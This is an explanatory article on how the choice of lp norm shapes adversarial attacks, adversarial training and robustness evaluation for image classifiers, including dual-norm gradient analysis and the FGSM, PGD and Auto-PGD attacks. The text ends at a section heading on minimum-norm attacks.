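# The Choice of Norm in Training and Testing Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Perturbations

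## What is a perturbation norm, and how do the common norms differ on an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make an image classifier get the image wrong, and it can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually define "small" with a norm, a rule that turns a whole pattern of pixel changes into one number for its size. They commonly use four such rules, one of which is not strictly a norm, and whether a change is small depends heavily on which rule they use.

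### Images, classifiers and attackers

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow most of the field in using one brightness value for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour picture, all between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so many perturbation sizes in this field are written as fractions of 255. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually take in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

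The classifier computes one score per class from this vector, $x$, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so it is near 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

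The perturbation, $\delta$, is the difference between the attacked image and the original, $x$. The attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size of $\delta$ allowed, measured in a stated norm. The attacked image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if $\delta$ is within the budget, its values all still lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier now gives the wrong class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also defines a targeted version, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong class. Most robustness figures are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts.

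These figures also usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner argue that this assumption is both cautious and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original network.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, ideally under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that ideal figure exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). So researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The count is an upper bound, since a better attack might have fooled the classifier on more images. The team's public leaderboard, also called RobustBench,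 uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. On that leaderboard, an ordinary network with no defence got 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, but 0.0% under attack, whether the perturbation was bounded in l-infinity or in l2.

### What each norm measures

For any $p \ge 1$, the lp norm of a perturbation with $d$ entries is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

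With $p=1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With $p=2$, it is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry accounts for more of the sum, and the limit is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one value.

An l-infinity budget limits the change to each value separately. The attacker can change all 3,072 values by the full amount at once, and leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow a larger change elsewhere. The result is typically a faint texture over the whole image.

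An l2 bound limits the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Because the changes are squared, moving one value by 0.5 uses as much of the limit as moving a hundred values by 0.05 each. Perturbations in this norm still tend to cover most of the image, but the attacker can put more of the change where the classifier is sensitive.

An l1 budget limits the total change across all values, however that change is distributed. A budget of 12 lets the attacker move twelve values from one end of the range to the other, or all 3,072 values by about 1/255 of the range. In practice, l1 attacks tend to change a fairly small set of values by a lot, although the norm does not require this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three l1 attacks against undefended networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. They then capped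 how far any single value could move while keeping the total budget the same. In all 18 combinations, they found a cap of 32/255 or lower that kept at least 95% of the attack's success (the median was 97%). The largest single change fell by a median of 80%. An l1 attack therefore need not be sparse, at least against undefended networks; results for adversarially trained networks were more mixed.

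The l0 count is the number of entries a perturbation changes, regardless of how much each one changes. More often it is the number of pixels changed, where a pixel counts once if any of its three colour values changes. Each altered pixel can change as much as the 0-to-1 range permits, so the perturbation is usually visible as scattered, odd-coloured dots on an otherwise unchanged image. Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a vector should double its norm, and doubling every change in a perturbation does not change the count.

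Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, stress that the set of perturbations within an l0 budget is not convex, so a point between two allowed perturbations may exceed the budget. With a budget of 20 pixels, for example, the average of two perturbations that each alter 20 pixels in different places alters 40. The l1, l2 and l-infinity sets are all convex, which makes them much easier to search with gradients.

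### The same change in four norms

Some arithmetic on a CIFAR-10 image shows how far apart the measures are.

| Change to the image | l0 (pixels) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 1,024 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Twenty pixels go from black to white | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |

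The changes in the two middle rows are practically the same size in l2. A shift of 8/255 in every value has an l2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Completely changing one pixel moves three values by at most 1 each, for a length of at most $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the uniform shift in l-infinity and about 32 times smaller in l1.

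The near-tie in l2 is a coincidence of CIFAR-10's dimensions, because a faint change across the whole image adds up to more on a larger image. On ImageNet, where the usual l-infinity budget is 4/255, the same calculation gives an l2 length of up to 6.1 and an l1 size of up to about 2,360. One pixel still contributes no more than 1.73 to the l2 length, so reaching a length of 6 requires changing about twelve pixels completely.

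Behind the table are two chains of inequalities, which hold for any vector with $d$ entries:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A norm ball is the set of all perturbations within a budget. By the first chain, if the budget is the same number in each norm, the l1 ball sits inside the l2 ball, which sits inside the l-infinity ball. The same number therefore allows very different changes. In l-infinity, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, because no value is further than 0.5 from the middle of the range, and no classifier can recover a label from that. In l2, the same budget is enough to shift every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. In l1, it is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by half the range.

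Depending on their budgets, one ball may contain the other, or the two may only partly overlap. The l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball when its budget is at least $\sqrt{d}$ times the l-infinity budget, and lies inside it when its budget is no larger than the l-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, those limits are 1.74 and 0.031. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the corresponding limits for l1 as 96.38 and 0.031. Between the limits, each ball holds perturbations that the other excludes. Testing both norms is worthwhile only in this case, because a network that withstands every perturbation in a larger ball also withstands every perturbation in a smaller ball inside it.

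Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose making budgets comparable across norms by setting $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 then corresponds to 1.74 in $\ell_2$ and 96.4 in $\ell_1$, far larger than the budgets people use in those norms.

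### The customary budgets

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 2 or 3 |
| l1 | 12 | 40 or 255 |
| l0 | 20 pixels | 200 pixels (100-class subset) |

The l-infinity values and the l2 value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 are those set by RobustBench. The l0 row comes from Zhong and Liu's experiments. On ImageNet, papers agree less on the values for norms other than l-infinity. Croce and Hein use 2 for l2 and 255 for l1, while *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses 3 for l2 and 40 for l1. An l1 robust accuracy on ImageNet means little unless the reader knows which value was used.

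Comparing scores across rows is risky for the same reason. On the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 entries for l-infinity and l2 came from the same paper and used the same architecture. They scored 66.56% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 82.32% at an l2 budget of 0.5. This gap doesn't show that l2 attacks are inherently weaker, because 0.5 is less than a third of the l2 length that the 8/255 budget allows. Scores have risen since. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a network with 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same l2 budget, and another with 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255.

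Some researchers test several norms together and report union accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack. Croce and Hein remark that the budgets are normally set so that no ball contains another, and the CIFAR-10 column satisfies this for l1, l2 and l-infinity. *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy at two sets of budgets for l-infinity, l2 and l1: (8/255, 1.5, 12) and (2/255, 0.5, 12). In the second set, a perturbation within the l-infinity budget has an l2 length of at most 0.43, so the l2 ball contains the entire l-infinity ball. With perfect attacks, adding the l-infinity test to that set could not lower union accuracy.

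### Adversarial training, the input gradient and the Jacobian

The most widely used defence builds the budget into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

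Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is training on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training reruns an approximate attack at each training step, which makes it slow. Mądry and colleagues worked with l-infinity, but the formula allows any norm, and a different norm gives a different training problem.

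An approach that takes less computation is to train the network so that small changes in the image barely change its output. Two measures of this sensitivity are common. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and has one entry per value, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the class scores with respect to the pixel values. It has one row per class and one column per pixel value, so it is 10 × 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

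A toy case makes both concrete. Suppose a greyscale image has three pixels, and a classifier computes two scores:

$$z_1 = 4x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad z_2 = 2x_2 + x_3 .$$

The Jacobian collects the coefficients:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take the image $(0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.5)$, and let class 1 be correct. The scores are 1.5 and 1.0, so the classifier is right, and softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.38. For cross-entropy with two classes, the input gradient is that probability times the difference between the wrong class's row and the correct one's:

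$$\nabla_x L \approx 0.38 \times (-4,\ 4,\ 1) \approx (-1.51,\ 1.51,\ 0.38).$$

Darkening the first pixel or brightening either of the other two raises the loss. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 changes all three pixels by that amount, producing $(0.4,\ 0.35,\ 0.6)$. The scores become 0.9 and 1.3, and the classifier now picks class 2.

The Jacobian depends only on how the scores change with the pixels, whereas the input gradient also depends on the label and the classifier's confidence. The Jacobian is the same for every image in this linear example, but in a deep network it varies from image to image, so measuring it at one image describes the network only near that image.

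The gradient is also a vector, so its size depends on the norm. It is 3.4 in l1, 2.2 in l2 and 1.5 in l-infinity. To a first approximation, the damage depends on the gradient's size in the dual of the attacker's norm, which is l1 for an l-infinity attack.

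## Why does the attack's norm decide which gradient norm matters?

The input gradient gives the rise in loss per unit of change in each pixel value, and the attack's norm determines how an attacker can distribute a small perturbation across those values. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker changes every value by the full amount, so every gradient entry adds to the rise in loss. An l1 limit applies to the total change, so the attacker puts all of it where the gradient is largest, and the other entries hardly matter.

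### The largest first-order rise

Let $g$ be the input gradient at the image $x$. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on it:

$$\sum_{i} g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

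Some perturbation always reaches the upper bound, so the largest first-order increase in the loss is exactly $\epsilon\|g\|_q$. The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm, and the condition on $p$ and $q$ pairs $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$, $\ell_1$ with $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ with itself.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked out the perturbation that reaches the ceiling:

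$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}} .$$

The exponent controls how far the attacker concentrates the change. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent falls to 0, and every value changes by the full $\epsilon$. At $p=2$ the exponent is 1, and each value changes in proportion to its gradient entry. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates on the value with the largest gradient entry.

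The l0 count is not a norm and has no dual, so it needs a separate argument. Suppose the attacker may change $k$ values, each by at most $c$. Changing value $i$ gains at most $c|g_i|$, so the attacker does best by changing the $k$ values with the largest $|g_i|$.

| Attack | Best first-order perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$ |
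| l2, budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| l1, budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ on the largest entry, in the direction of its sign | $\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ |
| l0, $k$ values, each moving by up to $c$ | $c$ on each of the $k$ largest entries, with their signs | $c$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute entries |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, produces the l-infinity perturbation. The l0 rise ranges from $c$ times the gradient's l-infinity norm when $k=1$, as in the l1 attack, to $c$ times its l1 norm when $k=d$, as in the l-infinity attack.

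These formulas ignore the limits of the pixel range. This has little effect for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, because the limits affect only values already close to 0 or 1. It matters more for l1, because no value can move by more than 1. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 must therefore change at least twelve values to use the full budget, and $12\,\|g\|_\infty$ overstates the rise unless twelve entries tie for the largest. In l0 attacks, the attacker should rank values by gradient entry times the room left to move. The first-order estimate is also least reliable for these attacks because the changes are so large.

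### A worked example

An image with four values might have an uneven gradient, $(3, -1, 0.5, 0.5)$, or an even one, $(1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25)$. Both have an l1 norm of 5.

| Attack | Best perturbation, uneven gradient | Rise, uneven | Rise, even |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l2, 0.2 | (0.185, −0.062, 0.031, 0.031) | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| l1, 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
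| l0, two values by 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The choice of norm matters more when the gradient is more uneven. At these budgets, the l1 and l-infinity attacks do equal damage with the even gradient, but with the uneven one the l1 attack does 2.4 times the damage of the l-infinity attack. A penalty on the gradient's l1 norm would be the same for both gradients, which is right if the attacker has an l-infinity budget but badly wrong if the attacker has an l1 budget.

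The example may also help explain why Shirian and colleagues could cap the largest single change in an l1 attack without weakening it much. If many gradient entries are nearly as large as the largest, spreading the change over them has almost the same effect as concentrating it on the largest.

### When the estimate is exact

The three-pixel classifier from earlier can be used to check this estimate. The loss gradient has an l1 norm of 3.4, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.34. The loss actually rises by 0.44, from 0.47 to 0.91. The estimate is too low because cross-entropy gets steeper as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the estimate is never too high, because the loss is convex in the pixel values and a convex function never falls below its tangent. For a deep network, the estimate can be too high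 or too low.

The gap between the two scores behaves more simply. It equals $4x_1 - 4x_2 - x_3$, whose coefficients have an l1 norm of 9, and the attack lowers it by exactly $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, from 0.5 to −0.4. For any linear score $w^\top x + b$, the dual norm gives the worst change with no approximation at all. Zhao turns this round to get the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary:

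$$\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For the toy image the distance is 0.056 in l-infinity, 0.087 in l2 and 0.125 in l1.

### One-step adversarial training as a penalty

Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted attack. If the first-order estimate replaces that worst case, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q\right],$$

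which is ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient in the dual norm. Lyu and colleagues proposed this as a family of penalties, one for each $p$. They weren't enthusiastic about the extremes. They considered the l1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions of the gradient alike, and the l-infinity penalty unappealing because it acts on only one entry. Their experiments mostly used l2. Both objections concern what makes a good general-purpose penalty, though, and neither bears on which penalty fits a given attacker.

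Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same correspondence for a common variant in which half of the loss comes from the clean image and half from an image attacked in one step. To first order,

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q .$$

Training on FGSM images therefore amounts to an l1 penalty on the gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. Training on one-step l2 attacks amounts to an l2 penalty, which is essentially double backpropagation, a technique introduced in 1991 to improve ordinary accuracy.

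The dual norm appears only when the perturbation is adversarial. If each value instead moved up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The l-infinity attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the gradient, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. On CIFAR-10, this is about 55 times as much if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude.

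The argument so far does not account for how training code usually computes the update, which is to treat the attacked image as a fixed input even though it depends on the network's parameters. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, showed that this shortcut still leads to the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the parameters is approximately the difference between two ordinary parameter gradients, one at the attacked image and one at the clean image, divided by the step size. An update that mixes clean and attacked images is therefore approximately an update on the penalised loss. They argued that several earlier training methods, including that of Lyu and colleagues, are special cases.

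The correspondence can be exact for a linear model with a margin loss. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $1$, and let the margin be $m = y(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. An attack within the budget lowers $m$ by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_q$. If the loss is $-m$, the strongest such attack raises it to $-m + \epsilon\|w\|_q$.

For the more usual hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, it is

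$$\max(0,\; 1-m+\epsilon\|w\|_q).$$

The hinge loss under attack equals the clean hinge loss plus the dual-norm penalty for every image with a margin below 1. The two are also equal when the margin is so large that both are zero. They differ for images in between, where the clean loss and its gradient are zero but an attack can still push the margin below 1. Adversarial training moves those images further from the boundary, but a gradient penalty has no effect on them.

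Lyu and colleagues point out that even linear regression has no easy exact solution when the weights form a matrix, because the attacker has to maximise a convex function.

In deep networks, the two kinds of training can diverge as $\epsilon$ grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with each method at a range of strengths, and adversarial training and its dual-norm penalty gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. They measured vulnerability with attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. This is good evidence that the two methods correspond at small $\epsilon$, but the usual 8/255 is about six times as large, so curvature can matter more.

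### An exact penalty at any budget

Recent mathematical work removes the small-budget assumption for one kind of problem. Let $u(x)$ be the output of a binary classifier, between 0 and 1, and let the loss be $|u(x)-y|$ with $y$ equal to 0 or 1. For an image of class 0, the worst loss is the highest value of $u$ within the budget. For an image of class 1, it is 1 minus the lowest. Subtracting the clean loss and dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves

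$$R_\epsilon(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} u(x+\delta) - u(x)}{\epsilon} & \text{if } y=0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{u(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} u(x+\delta)}{\epsilon} & \text{if } y=1.\end{cases}$$

The average of $R_\epsilon$ over the data is the adversarial total variation. At every budget $\epsilon$, adversarial training minimises exactly the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times this quantity. Where $u$ is smooth, $R_\epsilon(x)$ tends to the dual norm of the gradient of $u$ as the budget shrinks, so the dual-norm penalty is the small-budget limit of the exact penalty. At larger budgets the attack's norm still matters, but through the shape of the whole ball around each image, which the gradient at its centre cannot capture.

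In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) rewrote this penalty as a maximum over randomised attacks, which assign each image a probability distribution over the points within the attack's budget. They used that form to characterise the penalty's subgradients, the generalised derivatives an optimiser needs where a function has kinks. They also point out that ordinary adversarial training differentiates the loss at the attacked image, which is justified only if that image is the single worst one in the ball. They consider this assumption too strong for most practical cases.

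In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied which classifier such training picks when the network is a binary classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. They let the number of images and the number of units grow while the budget and the weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, shrink together. The budget has to shrink slowly; with $n$ images and $n$ units, $n^{-1/3}$ is slow enough. They proved that the trained networks then approach, along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit minimizes the sum of the average dual norm of its gradient and a multiple of a complexity measure that comes from the weight decay. The attack's norm therefore helps determine which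 classifier training picks among those that are equally good on clean data.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or training with cross-entropy attacks in the usual form, but Lunk and colleagues could test one of its predictions on both. An l1 penalty tends to drive many entries to zero, so training against l-infinity attacks should produce sparse gradients, and training against l2 attacks should not. They measured sparsity with Hoyer sparsity, which depends only on the ratio of a vector's l1 norm to its l2 norm. It is 0 when all entries have equal magnitude and 1 when only one entry is non-zero; the uneven gradient in the worked example scores 0.46. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, larger l-infinity training budgets gave sparser gradients. On CIFAR-10, training against l2 attacks did not increase sparsity, and neither did weight decay alone.

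Hoyer sparsity ignores the gradient's overall size, so smaller gradients alone don't explain the result. The result also suggests that l-infinity training makes a network's gradients more uneven, which is when a mismatch between penalty and attack does the most harm.

### Comparable budgets

The budgets in the worked example, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, follow the rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, with $d=4$. Under this rule the first-order rises always come in the same order:

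$$\epsilon_\infty\|g\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon_2\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon_1\|g\|_\infty ,$$

with equality only when all the gradient's entries have the same absolute size.

Their paper justifies the rule not only because it keeps the typical change per pixel constant, but also because it keeps the ratio of the image's l2 length to the perturbation's above a fixed floor. The second justification holds for $p \ge 2$ but fails for l1, because an attacker who puts the whole budget on one value produces a perturbation with $\sqrt d$ times the l2 length the rule is meant to allow. The l1 attacker in the worked example does this, producing a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the l2 attacker.

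When the gradient is even, the smallest of the customary CIFAR-10 budgets raises the loss most. If every entry has size $a$, then to first order a budget of 8/255 in l-infinity raises the loss by about $96a$, 0.5 in l2 by $28a$ and 12 in l1 by $12a$. The l2 attack raises the first-order loss more than the l-infinity attack only if the gradient is at least as concentrated as one spread evenly over about 254 of the 3,072 values.

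The customary budgets follow the rule more closely between datasets. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rule multiplies an l2 budget by 7 and an l1 budget by 49. People usually halve the l∞ budget, from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 4/255 on ImageNet. Halving the scaled l2 and l1 budgets too gives 1.75 and 294, compared with the 2 and 255 that Croce and Hein use.

### Why larger images make untrained networks more vulnerable

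The same rule predicts how vulnerability grows with image size. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a neuron connected to all $d$ pixel values a variance of about $1/d$, so that the size of its output does not depend on the number of inputs. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt d$. An l-infinity attacker can shift every pixel value by $\epsilon$, and the effects add up to a change in the output of about $\epsilon\, d/\sqrt d = \epsilon\sqrt d$. An earlier estimate had vulnerability growing in proportion to $d$ because it did not account for the weights shrinking as $d$ grows.

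Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this to deep networks. For random weights, they proved that

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_q \propto d^{\frac1q-\frac12} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_p\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q \propto \sqrt d$$

for every attack norm. The proof follows all the paths through the network from one pixel value to one class score. Each path contributes the product of its weights to the derivative, provided that every ReLU on it is active. After squaring and averaging over the random weights, the cross terms between paths vanish. A neuron with $n$ inputs contributes a factor of $2/n$ from the variance of its weights and $1/2$ from the chance that its ReLU is active, or $1/n$ in all. Summed over every path from every pixel value, these products come to exactly 1, so each value's share is $1/d$, and a typical derivative has size $1/\sqrt d$.

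The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- ReLUs follow all the neurons and block half of their inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path crosses a layer twice.
- Weights have mean 0 and variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights leading out of the same neuron or pixel value are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel value has the same pattern of connections to the output.

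Fully connected and convolutional networks roughly satisfy the theorem's assumptions at initialisation. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts. After training, the assumptions about the weights no longer hold.

The growth also comes partly from the budget rule. For l2 attacks, the whole factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from letting the budget grow with the image, because the gradient's l2 norm does not depend on image size. With a fixed l2 budget, the theorem predicts no growth. For l-infinity attacks, the budget is constant and the growth comes from the gradient.

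De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, reached a matching result without the first-order approximation. They proved that for random networks with very wide layers, the lp distance from an image to the decision boundary is, with high probability, at least $1/\sqrt d$ of the image's lp norm, up to logarithmic factors. This fraction is the same for every $p \ge 1$. In their experiments, the distances for trained networks were close to those for random networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and smaller by roughly half an order of magnitude on CIFAR-10.

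To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. The enlarged images contain no new information, so any added vulnerability must come from the network. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size, using different strengths of adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps.

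With weak or no adversarial training, the gradient's average l1 norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability rose with it. Clean accuracy did not depend on input size. Stronger adversarial training slowed the norm's growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The test attacks were only 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the result applies where the first-order estimate works best.

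*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports a similar decline under a much larger l-infinity budget of 0.1. A small ReLU network became less robust each time its MNIST images were enlarged, from 28 up to 112 pixels a side. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics from each batch of images, made the network about 40% less robust at every size.

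Copied pixels are artificial, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested networks on real photographs from a 12-class subset of ImageNet, shrunk to different sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. With adversarial training, however, the networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full 256-pixel images than on the shrunken ones.

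## How do the standard l-infinity and l2 attacks work?

The standard attacks solve one of two problems. FGSM and PGD set a limit on the perturbation's norm and search within that limit for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify the input.

A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy at one budget, and the tester has to run it again for any other. A minimum-norm attack returns the distance from each image to the closest adversarial example it finds. The share of images with a distance above $\epsilon$ is the robust accuracy at $\epsilon$, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$. Like any robust accuracy measured by an attack, this curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

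### Attacks within a fixed budget: FGSM and PGD

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives the best first-order l-infinity perturbation and requires only one gradient computation. A targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the target class. On an ordinary MNIST network with 99.2% clean accuracy, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy to 6.4%. FGSM does much worse when the loss curves within the budget, because it uses the gradient only at the original image.

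PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. It works as follows:

1. Start at the image or, more often, at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient $g$ and take a step of size $\alpha$. The step is $\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$ in l-infinity and $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$ in l2.
3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back.
4. Clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 1, and return to step 2.

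The projection depends on the norm. In l-infinity it cuts off each entry separately, and in l2 it shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \max(-\epsilon,\ \min(\epsilon,\ \delta_i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

With a budget of 0.25, the l-infinity projection changes the perturbation $(0.3, -0.4)$ to $(0.25, -0.25)$, and the l2 projection changes it to $(0.15, -0.2)$. The l2 projection keeps the perturbation's direction, while the l-infinity projection can change it. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards never makes the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original image is already within that range and clipping can only move a pixel value closer to its original. The l1 projection is more complicated, and the next section covers it.

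More steps and more random starts make PGD stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

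They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD.

That conjecture assumes a well-tuned PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed several of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), leaves only the number of steps for the tester to choose. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, it resumes from the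 best point so far.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

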